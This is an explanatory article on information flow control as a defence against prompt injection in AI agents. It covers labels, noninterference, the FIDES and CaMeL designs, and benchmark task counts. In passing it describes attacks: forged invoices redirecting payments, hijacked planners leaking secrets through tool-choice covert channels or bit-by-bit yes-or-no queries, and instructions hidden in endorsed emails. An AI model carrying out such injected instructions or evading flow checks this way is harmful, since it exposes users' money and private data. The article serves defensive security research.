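# What information flow control costs AI agents and their users

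## How flow policies work in an agent and what they can cost

Information flow control is a computer security technique that limits where data may go, and what it may influence, after a program has read it. Ordinary access control determines who may open a file, but not what a program does with the contents afterwards. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) surveys three decades of research on enforcing these further limits. Security researchers have since applied the technique to AI agents, which read a lot of text from strangers and can also send email, change files and spend money. If the data is labelled correctly and the rules are right, information flow control blocks whole classes of attack that most other defences only make less likely. It also blocks some work that the user wanted done.

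An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model requests them. The software sends the model the conversation so far, called the model's context. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, such as one that reads an inbox. After running a tool, the software adds the result to the context and queries the model again, repeating this until the model answers. Anything in the context can affect what the model does next.

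Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model carries them out as if the user had typed them. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the attack works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this inside the model, and advises developers to constrain the agent's actions with ordinary deterministic software. Information flow control is one way to do this.

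### Labels and two rules

A flow policy is a rule about which data may reach which recipient or influence which action. The rule refers to labels attached to the data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trusted. Most recent work on agents takes its definitions from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft.

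When an agent derives new data from several inputs, the software gives the result the join of their labels, which is at least as restrictive as each of them. For reader lists the join is the intersection. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

For integrity, one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted.

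Labels are harder to track precisely through a language model than through a conventional program, where developers can often trace which variable fed which. A model processes its context as one stream of tokens (words and fragments of words) from many sources, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of which parts to label separately as an open challenge. Costa and colleagues cautiously assume that everything in the context influenced everything the model then writes. Once untrusted or confidential data enters the context, the whole context is therefore tainted, and every later tool request inherits its label.

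Two rules do most of the work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them trusted action and permitted flow:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take a consequential action only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. A consequential action is a tool call with effects that matter outside the agent, such as paying, sending or deleting.
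- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data somewhere only if everyone who will receive it may read it.

The policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks the labels before each tool call. As Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it, the engine can allow the call, block it or ask a person to review it. The model's judgement plays no part in the check, so fooling the model is not enough to get past the engine. The permitted flow rule only guarantees that data does not reach people who may not read it. It does not prevent prompt injection on its own, and a hijacked agent could still delete the user's files.

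### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent to read an invoice that Acme emailed them and pay it. The user's request starts out trusted and public. The email is untrusted because anyone can send one. The software infers who may read it from the addresses on it.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read data derived from it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | trusted | anyone | The loop starts |
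| The model requests the email | trusted | anyone | The engine allows the call, since reading an email is not consequential |
| The invoice enters the context | untrusted | the user and Acme | The context is now tainted |
| The model requests the bank transfer | untrusted | the user and Acme | The engine blocks the payment under the trusted-action rule |

The engine blocks the transfer whether the invoice is genuine or forged, because an integrity label records where a text came from and nothing about its contents. Blocking a legitimate action that the user wanted is called over-blocking. The reader list can also cause over-blocking. If the user next asks the agent to forward the invoice to an outside accountant, the permitted-flow rule blocks the forward because the accountant's address was not on the original email.

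### Keeping the invoice out of the model's sight

An agent can avoid the block by handling text that its planning model never sees. The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which splits the work between two models. The planning model talks to the user and can request tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the restricted text and returns an answer. Ordinary software between them stores both the text and the answer in named variables and shows the planning model only the names, a technique called variable hiding. Costa and colleagues adopted it in FIDES, but their software hides a tool result only when adding it to the context would make the context's label more restrictive, so other results stay visible.

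The invoice task then runs like this.

1. The planning model requests the email. The software stores the text as #invoice, with the label "untrusted; readers: user and Acme", and puts only the name into the context. The context stays trusted and public.
2. The planning model needs an account number, so it writes a question for the quarantined model and attaches the name #invoice. The software fills in the text, runs the query and stores the answer as #account. The answer takes the join of the labels of everything that went into the query, so it is untrusted as well. The context has not changed.
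3. The planning model sends another query for the sum due. The software stores that answer as #amount, with the same label as #account.
4. The planning model requests a transfer of #amount to #account. It decided on this in a trusted context. The software now swaps in the real values, and each brings its own untrusted label to the check.

The strictness of the trusted-action rule determines whether the payment goes through. Costa and colleagues' basic rule requires the call and all its arguments (the values passed to the tool) to be trusted, so the engine blocks the transfer. In their benchmark experiments, they used a looser rule for most tools, including the one that sends money. This rule checks only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments, so the transfer succeeds.

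The looser version protects the choice of action but does not protect the payee. An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox never reaches the planning model, but if the email contains a forged account number, the agent follows the steps the user asked for and sends the money to the attacker. Girrens and Wang (2026) illustrate this in *SPA* with an Acme invoice that an agent retrieves and stores on Monday and pays on Tuesday. Their agent fixes its whole plan before it runs any tool, then checks the arguments as well as the calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, it completed 53.0 percent of tasks without the flow checks and 29.0 percent with them. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to plans that feed untrusted tool outputs into actions requiring trusted input, as paying an invoice does. Two agents that both enforce "trusted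 action" can therefore offer quite different protection, and their completion rates are hard to compare without knowing which arguments each one checks.

A policy can also set different rules for different arguments of a tool call. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient while letting the body depend on untrusted text. A similar policy for invoices would have the agent take the account from the user's saved payees and only the amount from the email. A forger could then inflate the amount but not redirect the payment. The policy would still block a new supplier's first invoice, because the supplier would not yet be a saved payee.

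Variable hiding helps less when the plan itself depends on the text. "Pay the invoice if it matches my order" is a data-dependent task, meaning that the correct sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds in the data. The planning model needs the result of the comparison before it can choose the next step. It can open the variable, but that taints the context and brings back the original block. FIDES has a narrower option, in which the planning model sees only a yes or no from the quarantined model. A policy may accept so small an answer, since an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. But Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a yes or no on whether a draft is approved for external release carries almost no information, yet can decide whether confidential data leaves the organisation. The answer about the invoice likewise decides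 whether it gets paid, and whoever wrote the invoice may be able to push the quarantined model towards "yes".

### Label creep, and two ways to relax a label

Under these rules, the label on a context can become more restrictive during a task, and nothing in the agent's normal operation makes it less restrictive. Label creep is the build-up of restrictive labels until they interfere with ordinary actions. The problem is much older than language models. The US Defense Department's "orange book" standard for secure systems prescribed run-time labelling of this general kind, which Sabelfeld and Myers judged too restrictive for general use. They favoured analysing a program's code before it runs. This doesn't help with an agent that decides each step as it goes, although a design like SPA, which plans every step in advance, recovers some of the benefit.

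An example from Microsoft shows how quickly reader lists shrink. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The engine correctly blocks the agent from sending Marco a reply without approval. By the same rule, it would also block a reply to Priya about her own figures, because Marco's email is in the context too.

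Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers, lists among the current limitations that one untrusted item makes the rest of a run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. Dividing a job among several agents with separate contexts can slow the spread of untrusted labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated such teams and found that even an ideal layout of agents could not reliably prevent the spread. They conclude that agents also need some way to lower a label.

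Exceptions to a flow policy take two forms. Declassification is a deliberate, permitted release of confidential data to a wider audience. For example, Alex could declassify the reply so that it can go to Priya. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. The user could check that the Acme invoice is genuine and endorse it. The planning model could then read it without tainting the context, and the payment could proceed.

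Endorsing data is different from approving an action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a to-do list of ten items that arrives in an untrusted email. If the user endorses the email, the agent can work through all ten items. If the agent reads the list without endorsement, the user has to approve ten separate calls. Endorsement saves nine interruptions but grants broader permission, since it would also cover an eleventh item that someone had slipped into the email. Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into their agent, Prudentia, but left out general declassification because they think the appropriateness of releasing private data depends so much on the situation that the user should approve each release individually.

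### Where the costs fall

When a call breaks a rule, the agent's developer can have the engine refuse it or show the user an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny the action before it runs. Refusal tends to leave tasks unfinished and prompting interrupts the user, so neither the task completion rate nor the number of prompts means much without the other.

Failed tasks are the drawback that benchmarks report most often, usually through the task completion rate, the share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly. Some of these failures come from the model rather than the flow policy. Costa and colleagues saw GPT-4o mix up variable names and fetch untrusted data it did not need, and a more capable model makes fewer such mistakes.

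Some tasks are impossible under a policy, however good the model is. If the policy requires trusted arguments and the account number appears only in the untrusted invoice, no sequence of permitted calls pays Acme. Someone has to endorse the data, approve the call or change the policy. Stricter security properties rule out more tasks, up to noninterference, which requires that changing a protected input has no effect on the outputs the policy shields from it.

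Flow control can reduce the number of approvals an agent requests as well as increase it. Many agents without flow control already ask before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only about calls that fail a check. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations missed this reduction because they compared protected agents working without human help to unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals.

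The hardest drawback to detect is that users may approve requests without thinking. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, which psychologists call habituation. A prompt to pay the Acme invoice protects users only if they compare the account number with one known to be Acme's. Benchmarks without human participants cannot measure this problem. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, assume that a human reviewer would stop any harmful call that an injection caused.

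Flow control also uses extra tokens and time, because each query to a quarantined model is another model call. It also creates labelling work for developers. To connect a new tool server through Microsoft's prototype gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that propagates its labels, and assign it a policy.

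## Tasks that strict noninterference makes impossible

Noninterference is the strictest flow property. Working out what an agent could still do while fully satisfying it helps show which tasks a flow policy makes impossible even for a perfect model.

### A definition from 1982

In 1974 Bell and LaPadula published a model of access control for systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. The model described mechanisms for preventing illegal information flows but did not define what it means for a system to have none. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* gives this gap as a motive for later definitions.

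Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, based their definition on what people can see. Group G does not interfere with group H if nothing that G's members do with their commands affects what H's members see. To check this, take any sequence of commands w, delete every command that came from G, and run the machine on both versions. Each user u in H must get the same output:

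output to u after w = output to u after (w without G's commands)

This has to hold for every possible w. In a military system, G might be the users cleared for top secret and H everyone below them. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the theory with giving military multilevel security policies a formal basis.

For agents, it is easier to compare two runs that differ only in the protected input. This version follows from the original. If two histories are identical once G's commands are removed, each must give u the same output as the shared remainder, so both must give u the same output.

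Checking for noninterference requires comparing runs because a single run rarely proves anything. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that a ban on certain behaviours cannot capture a security property. An agent that tells a stranger "no" has done nothing suspicious, but the answer leaks information if the agent would have said "yes" had the user's private data been different.

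Software that follows only one run of a program can miss a leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example in CaMeL, an agent whose planning model writes a program that other software runs under flow checks. The leaking program starts with two variables, tmp and rich, both true. If the user's bank balance is above some threshold, it sets tmp to false. If tmp is still true, it sets rich to false. If rich is still true, it emails a stranger. The stranger gets an email exactly when the balance is high. But on that run the program skips the line that would have changed rich, so CaMeL never labels rich as secret and lets the email through.

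A language model can act differently on the same mailbox from one run to the next, so Garby and colleagues require that changing the protected input not change the probability of any visible outcome. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that every program in their small language for agents has this property. The theorem does not rule out leaks through a program's failure to finish, and an explicit command called "endorse" can relax the integrity requirement. Full noninterference is therefore achievable for agents, but it limits the tasks they can complete.

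### Two mailboxes

For integrity, strict noninterference means that nothing untrusted people write may affect the agent's consequential actions. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the one unpaid invoice in the inbox. Consider two possible inboxes that differ only in that invoice, which is honest in both cases but asks for a payment of 120 to A in one and 80 to B in the other.

Noninterference requires the agent to make the same payment whether the invoice came from A or B. Paying A 120 is wrong if the invoice came from B, paying B 80 is wrong if it came from A, and paying nothing is wrong in both cases. No agent that satisfies noninterference can therefore complete the task in both cases. This is true however capable the model is, and it would also be true of a human clerk working under the same rule.

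Choosing at random doesn't help either. Say the agent pays 120 to A with probability p and 80 to B with probability q. These probabilities must be the same for both mailboxes, and p + q can't exceed 1. If the two mailboxes are equally likely, the agent is right with probability (p + q)/2, which is at most one half. With n equally likely contents that each need a different action, the same reasoning limits the success rate to 1/n, or 1 percent for a hundred possible invoices. The agent can reach this limit by always taking the same one of those actions.

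When some contents are more likely than others, an agent that cannot read them can succeed at most as often as the most common one occurs. It can therefore handle a bill that is nearly always the same, much as a bank handles a standing order.

The agent may still ask the user for the account and the amount, because it can ask the same question whatever is in the invoice. The user's answer is trusted, so the payment can depend on it. But to answer, the user has to read the invoice, which is the job they wanted to hand over to the agent.

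The proof applies only to the outputs that the policy protects. The looser version of the trusted-action rule checks the call but ignores the labels of its arguments. Under that rule, the agent can pay the invoice because "transfer #amount to #account" is the same call for both mailboxes. The choice of call satisfies noninterference, although the payment does not. The task becomes impossible again if the request is "pay the invoice if it matches my order". The agent should then make a transfer for one mailbox but not the other, so the two runs differ even when variables hide the values.

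Noninterference is arguably the wrong goal, because an agent has to read data in order to decide. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a weaker goal, that untrusted data should affect the decision only through its task-relevant content. This would allow different payments in the two cases. But it is hard to enforce with integrity labels, because they don't distinguish the relevant parts of a text from the rest. It also wouldn't prevent fraud that uses a forged account number, because the account number on an invoice is highly relevant to the task.

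### A question about Friday

For confidentiality, the protected input is private data, and the outputs are whatever outsiders can observe. Suppose only the user may read their calendar, and someone outside the company emails to ask whether the user is free on Friday. In one possible calendar Friday is empty, and in the other the user has a dentist's appointment that day.

If an outsider asks whether the user is free, a truthful agent says "yes" when the user is free and "no" when the user is busy, so the outsider learns something private. Noninterference requires the same reply in both cases. The agent can always say yes, always say no, or always decline to answer, but none of these answers the question correctly in both cases. Staying silent only when the user is busy doesn't help, because the outsider can infer the answer from the silence.

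The limit from the invoice example also applies here. If the user is busy nine Fridays out of ten, an agent that always says "no" is right 90 percent of the time without opening the calendar. It leaks nothing about this particular Friday, but it is not very useful because it also says "no" when the user is free.

Costa and colleagues considered enforcing noninterference in FIDES but judged it too restrictive. They write that, in practice, it would mean forbidding any tool that may write something public after any tool that may have read something secret. They settled for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that doesn't cover information leaked through the choice and order of tool calls.

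That enforcement rule blocks more than noninterference does. Suppose the agent has already opened the calendar, and the outsider asks for the office's postal address. The right answer is the same whatever the calendar contains, so giving it reveals nothing and noninterference permits it. The rule blocks it anyway because the context is tainted. Failures of this kind come from coarse labels, and better tracking could in principle remove them, but it would not make the question about Friday answerable.

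### Which tasks an agent can do without looking

Costa and colleagues turned this distinction into definitions. A task consists of a user's request, a list of tools and a set D of possible datastores, meaning the possible contents of the inbox, calendar and so on. For each datastore d in D, some set of action sequences solves the task. The task is data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it for every d:

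⋂ (solutions for d, leaving out queries to the model) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise the task is data-dependent. The definition fits the paper's own examples only if a call that passes a hidden variable counts as the same call whatever the variable contains, which the paper leaves implicit. Without this convention, even forwarding an email would be data-dependent, because different emails produce different messages.

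Under the third definition, a planner (the part of the agent that decides on the next step) *realizes* a task under a given model if the actions it produces solve the task for every d in D. This is a stronger requirement than passing a benchmark, which normally tests one datastore per task. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that could not read the contents of its variables. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it correctly picked the only transaction dated 1 January. If there had been two transactions on that date, it would have had to guess.

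They then asked which designs could do each of three email tasks while obeying the informal rule that a tool call is safe if the model generated it only from trusted inputs.

| Task | Basic agent | Hidden variables | Hidden variables and a quarantined model | FIDES with a yes-or-no query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the top three emails to a colleague | breaks the rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Summarise them and send the summary | breaks the rule | only by opening the emails, which breaks the rule | yes | yes |
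| Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | breaks the rule | only by opening the emails, which breaks the rule | cannot decide without seeing an answer | yes, if the policy accepts one untrusted bit |

The basic agent can do all three tasks, but it reads the emails into its context first and so breaks the rule every time.

Forwarding is easy for the other designs because the planning model only needs to know where the emails should go. Summarizing requires a model to read the emails, and the quarantined model can do that. An email could tell the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which the colleague would then receive, but it couldn't make the agent call a different tool.

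The calendar task is data-dependent because the agent should create an event only if the inbox contains a meeting request. The planning model therefore needs at least a yes or no from the quarantined model, which FIDES can reveal to it. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool. The quarantined model can also choose from a short list, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". Costa and colleagues acknowledge that revealing even one untrusted bit technically breaks their rule, though they think a policy can reasonably allow it.

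The "yes" entries in the table apply when only the choice of call is shielded. If the wording of a message is shielded too, noninterference also rules out forwarding and summarising, because two inboxes with different emails would have to produce the same message.

### Four kinds of impossible task

Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in data. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of tasks in which useful instructions turn up along the way. In one, a friend emails to ask for a replacement light bulb, to be bought through the friend's own shopping account. In another, a code-hosting service reports a conflict, with an instruction to fetch the latest version first. If a stranger's text determines which action is right, the task is another case of the two-mailbox problem, which no label can solve.

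Many real cases are easier to solve than that. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so every email body was untrusted regardless of sender. They report that many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and that FIDES blocked most of the resulting banking actions. If the user wrote the file, a label that recorded its author would let the agent follow those instructions.

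An agent can also plan for some instructions before they arrive. One bank in AgentDyn requires a one-time code for any transfer above $500. If the user has named the amount and the planning model has the bank's rule, the model can include the code in its plan from the start and pass it as a hidden variable.

**Choosing a recipient from data.** Suppose the user wants the minutes sent to everyone on an attendance list that arrived by email. The recipients depend on the list, so the task is impossible if the policy keeps untrusted data from influencing the choice of recipient. Such a policy is reasonable because an attacker could add an address to the list. But if the list comes from the user's own calendar, the task is blocked only because the label is too coarse. A coarse label can also block a reply to the sender of an email. Mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address, as Costa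 and colleagues point out, so software could label that field as trusted and the body as untrusted.

Labels can also be too permissive. In one of Costa and colleagues' worked examples, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The software hid the channel names and the text of the messages, but not how many messages each channel returned, and the planning model chose the channel whose list was empty. Anyone who can post in a channel can change its message count, so the choice depended on untrusted people even though every label check passed.

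Under strict noninterference, an agent can't let a private fact determine an action that outsiders can see, because the action would reveal something about the fact. If a user says "order the more expensive gift if my balance allows it", the shop learns something about the balance from the order. There is no leak if the observer is already allowed to know the fact. A bank knows the user's balance, so it learns nothing new when the agent moves money between the user's own accounts because the balance is high. A policy that treats every outgoing call as public would block that transfer for no benefit. The agent can also report the private fact to the user and let them reply to the outsider, which takes the user some time but doesn't break the policy.

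**Negotiating** conflicts with both versions of the property. Suppose the agent is selling the user's car, and the user has privately told it not to go below 8,000. A buyer offers 8,500. The agent should accept, but it should have refused if the minimum had been 9,000, so the buyer learns something about the minimum from either response. If the agent answers truthfully, a buyer who knows that the minimum lies between 8,000 and 10,000 can ask "would you take this much?" five times, halving the range each time, and narrow it to about 63. The buyer's offers also have to influence whether the agent sells the car, which is a consequential action.

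The user can avoid part of the problem by negotiating less and setting a fixed, public asking price. The agent's replies then no longer depend on anything private, although the buyer's offer still decides whether there is a sale. If the agent has also read the user's emails about debts, a coarse label causes another problem, because the context carries the emails' label even though the agent doesn't need them to reply to the buyer. A separate agent that knows only the minimum price could at worst reveal that price.

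Gregory and colleagues draw a related distinction between avoidable and unavoidable spread of restrictive labels in their simulations of agent teams. They count spread as avoidable only if it exceeds the spread in an ideal layout for the same task. Their ideal layout still gives an agent the combined label of everything it has seen. The remaining spread is therefore the minimum for that way of labelling, and some of it could come from tasks that noninterference would permit.

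### Six tasks or twenty

Variable hiding is most useful on data-independent tasks, as Kolluri and colleagues also note, so its value depends on how often people want data-dependent ones. Two groups counted the data-dependent tasks in AgentDojo and got quite different results.

Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 of the benchmark's user tasks by hand. They published percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

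| AgentDojo suite | Tasks | Data-dependent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 2 | 5.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 7 | 43.8% |
| Slack | 21 | 9 | 42.9% |
| All | 97 | 20 | 20.6% |

The total could be off by one or so. Their list of individual tasks has an eighth data-dependent task in banking, and it puts one Slack task in two categories.

Li and colleagues write that only 6 of the 97 tasks require dynamic planning, meaning that an agent could not predict the whole sequence of tool calls from the user's request. Paying a bill from a named file does not require it, because the agent can predict that it will read the file and then send the money. Costa and colleagues' definition gives the same result for this example, since a quarantined model can extract the payee and the amount into variables.

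The two tests can give different results when the tool names are predictable but the planning model still needs to see the data. For example, a user might ask an agent to read a file and update the user's details as it says. The agent will predictably read the file and then make the update, but if the file determines which details need changing, no single call with fixed arguments is right for every possible file. Li and colleagues would probably call this task static, while Costa and colleagues would call it data-dependent. This may account for much of the gap, but Li and colleagues don't identify their six tasks, so nobody can compare the two lists task by task.

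Careful people can also disagree about which AgentDojo tasks are data-independent. Data independence is defined over a set of possible datastores, but AgentDojo supplies only one for each task. If the set contains only that datastore, every solvable task is data-independent, because some sequence of calls solves it. Whoever classifies the tasks therefore has to imagine what else the inbox or the file might have contained.

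The count of six is more relevant for an agent that commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything. The count of twenty is closer for an agent like FIDES, which plans as it goes but keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. Neither count includes the effect of policies that also check arguments. Costa and colleagues put another 51 tasks in a category where a quarantined model has to process hidden text. Under a policy that requires trusted arguments, any of these tasks that use that model's output in a payment or a booking also become impossible.

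These results don't show how common such tasks are in ordinary use. Their share ranges from 5 to 44 percent across suites of the same benchmark, so the mix of work matters more than the average. Li and colleagues think real work is much more open-ended than AgentDojo's tasks, and they designed all 60 tasks in AgentDyn to need dynamic planning.

### What an exception has to buy back

Hardly anyone enforces noninterference in full. Even a login screen violates it, because rejecting a guess reveals that the guess was not the password. So readers may fairly question why a proof about noninterference matters.

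Goguen and Meseguer allowed for exceptions in their 1982 paper by also defining conditional noninterference, in which a group's commands must have no effect while some condition on the system's history holds. They mention declassification as one use. An approval prompt also fits this form, because what strangers write has no effect on payments unless the user has approved the payment. However, Goguen and Meseguer objected to the usual practice of calling some programs "trusted" and letting them break the rules, and wanted a precise policy for those programs too.

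The two-mailbox proof shows how to measure what an exception achieves. Suppose an exception lets the agent's action depend on the untrusted email, but only through a value with k possibilities. The agent has one best action for each value, so it can usefully choose among at most k actions. If there are n equally likely emails that need different actions, the agent is right at most k/n of the time, compared with 1/n without the exception. A yes-or-no answer is enough to choose correctly between A's invoice and B's if the agent already has both sets of payment details from a trusted source. With a hundred possible invoices, the same answer raises the limit from 1 percent to 2 percent. For the agent to pay any new supplier, the exception has to let through an entire account number.

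An attacker can send any email that an honest supplier could, so letting an email determine which of k actions the agent takes gives the attacker the same choice. The policy can control which actions are on the list, and a forged email that can only switch a payment between two saved payees does much less damage than one that can name any account.

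## How far a policy can be relaxed and still guarantee something

Noninterference rules out so much ordinary work that practical flow policies let some information through. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a gap between full information flow control, which gives formal guarantees but has had limited practical impact, and lightweight tracking tools, which help find bugs but offer no formal assurance. Most agent designs fall between the two.

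To compare policies, it helps to assume that an attacker has emailed the user, and that the planning model has read the email and now follows every instruction in it. The labels are correct and the policy engine works. Any remaining guarantee must come from the engine.

The relaxations below are ordered roughly from strict to loose. The order is inexact because some let more data out, while others change who decides.

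### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sorted the many published definitions of permitted release by what information gets out, who controls its release, where in the system the release happens, and when. A policy can control one of these well and still leak information because it neglects another. In their example, a policy releases at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. It doesn't restrict who picks the digits, so an attacker who asks for different ones each time has all sixteen after four purchases. A hijacked agent could easily do this, since it makes the requests.

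Limiting what information a policy releases can also protect a secret less than it seems to. Anyone who can make enough guesses at a login screen will learn the password, so a policy that lets people compare guesses with a secret eventually lets them learn it. The only protection is that this takes a long time, which Sabelfeld and Sands classify under "when".

They suggest that the same questions apply to endorsement. For example, a rule that software may trust a document only after verifying its digital signature limits when endorsement can happen.

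### Explicit secrecy

In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues set out to define precisely what taint tracking achieves. Taint tracking follows data as a program copies it or calculates with it, but does not track what the program reveals by which branch it takes.

To check for explicit secrecy, take one run of a program. Keep the steps that changed or output data, and drop the tests that decided which steps to run. This leaves a fixed list of operations. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such list, changing the secrets makes no difference to what outsiders see. In Costa and colleagues' version for agents, g is the combined effect of a run's steps on stored data. For any two datastores d₁ and d₂ that differ only in their secrets:

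public part of g(d₁) = public part of g(d₂)

A program can satisfy explicit secrecy without satisfying noninterference, or the reverse, so explicit secrecy is not strictly a weaker form of noninterference. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a secret number is zero and 2 otherwise. It satisfies explicit secrecy because each run outputs a constant, but it violates noninterference because the output reveals whether the secret is zero. A second program outputs the secret if it is zero and outputs 0 otherwise. It satisfies noninterference because it always outputs 0, but it violates explicit secrecy because it copies the secret to the output when the secret is zero.

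Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference bars nearly all public output once an agent has read private data. They had precedents, including TaintDroid, a tool that detects mobile apps sending private data to third parties. They believe explicit secrecy, combined with ordinary rules about sequences of actions, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

With this relaxation, the engine still stops the hijacked agent from emailing the user's calendar to the attacker. But the agent can signal through its choice of tools. Suppose it has eight tools that take no arguments and that the policy treats as harmless, such as one that refreshes a shared page, and outsiders can see which one it uses. Each call carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten calls carry 30 bits, enough to spell out any nine-digit number. The attacker's email can tell the agent how to encode the number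 as tool calls. The policy could treat every visible call as a way of sending data, but that brings back much of the restriction that Costa and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring branches is especially unsafe when the code is malicious, because the attacker chooses which flows to exploit. A hijacked planner may have instructions to leak data through branches, which a programmer writing an ordinary app rarely sets out to do.

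The definition itself also poses a difficulty, because Schoepe and colleagues leave the designer to decide which parts of a system count as data and which as control. That choice determines how strict the definition is, from passing every program when everything counts as control to a form of noninterference when everything counts as data. A language model's context is both data and control. Costa and colleagues put the agent's conversation on the control side and the tools' storage on the data side. Read literally, their definition then does not count it as a leak when the model reads a secret and retypes it into an email. FIDES is stricter than the definition in this respect and blocks the email, because its checks label the whole context.

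### Answers of a few bits

When the quarantined model in FIDES answers yes or no, or picks from a list, the software records that type of response in the answer's label. A policy can then accept these untrusted answers while refusing free text.

The guarantee limits how much information each answer can carry. An answer with k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice of three about 1.6. But one yes-or-no answer for each of 200 emails can carry 200 bits (25 bytes) in total, enough for 25 characters of plain text or a whole 128-bit encryption key. FIDES's labels don't include this total, because the join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no. A designer who wants a limit for the whole task also has to keep a running count of the bits.

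The 200 bits are an upper limit both on what the answers can leak (confidentiality) and on what the emails' senders can contribute to the plan (integrity). The true figure is lower if some answers are predictable.

The limit doesn't determine which bits get through. Normally, a planner might check whether each email requests a meeting. But a planner that has already read the attacker's text could check whether the first bit of a stored password is 1, then the second, and so on. Every answer would have an approved type, even though the attacker had chosen all 200 questions. Typed answers therefore protect much better if the planner has never seen the attacker's text in any other form.

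A type also restricts only the form of an answer. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues describe a framework in *APPA* (2026) that can send a disposable copy of the agent to read untrusted text and accept back only a value of an approved form. They acknowledge that a hijacked copy can still return a false value that fits the approved form.

### Release decided in a trusted context

Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to deal with attackers who exploit a permitted release. A system has this property if an attacker who interferes with it learns no more than one who only watches.

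*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, illustrates robustness with a short program that publishes a secret z if x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program publishes anything, and one who can copy another secret into z controls what it publishes. The release is robust only if attackers can do neither.

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives an even shorter example, a program that publishes u × s, where s is secret and u starts at zero but can be tampered with. Someone who only watches the output sees 0 and learns nothing about s, while someone who sets u to 1 can read s. An email in a planner's context can act like u. The agent would release nothing private without the email, but an attacker can word the email so that the agent sends out the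 user's calendar.

An engine can enforce robust declassification by allowing declassification only when the context and all the arguments are trusted. Costa and colleagues point out that the trusted-action rule gives a form of this property when used without the permitted-flow rule. A hijacked planner then can't declassify anything, because its context is untrusted, no matter how easily the model is manipulated.

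The trusted-action rule must check the labels on a call's arguments as well as the context the call came from. Suppose a planner that has read nothing untrusted sends the board a hidden variable containing a summary of the week's mail. One of the emails tells the quarantined model writing the summary to add the salary figures from another message. If the model complies, the attacker has chosen part of what the call releases, even though the call came from a trusted context. A version of the rule that ignores argument labels therefore doesn't give robust declassification.

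Even with the arguments checked, the property doesn't limit how much an agent releases. An agent that posts the user's whole diary on a public page, where attackers can read it, satisfies the property as long as they can't influence the posting. The property also permits releases caused by the model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues treat a release from a trusted context as intentional, but they note that models sometimes misread the user's intentions even when all the data is trusted. Myers and colleagues say that robustness is not a complete test of whether a release is safe.

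### Endorsing one item

Robust declassification was also too strict for many systems, because useful releases of information often depend on something an outsider supplied. Myers and colleagues therefore defined a looser version, qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data influence a release once someone has explicitly endorsed that data.

If a user endorses one email, all other untrusted text stays untrusted, and the permitted-flow rule still applies. But an attacker can now hide an instruction in that email where the user may not notice it, such as in the eleventh item on the to-do list.

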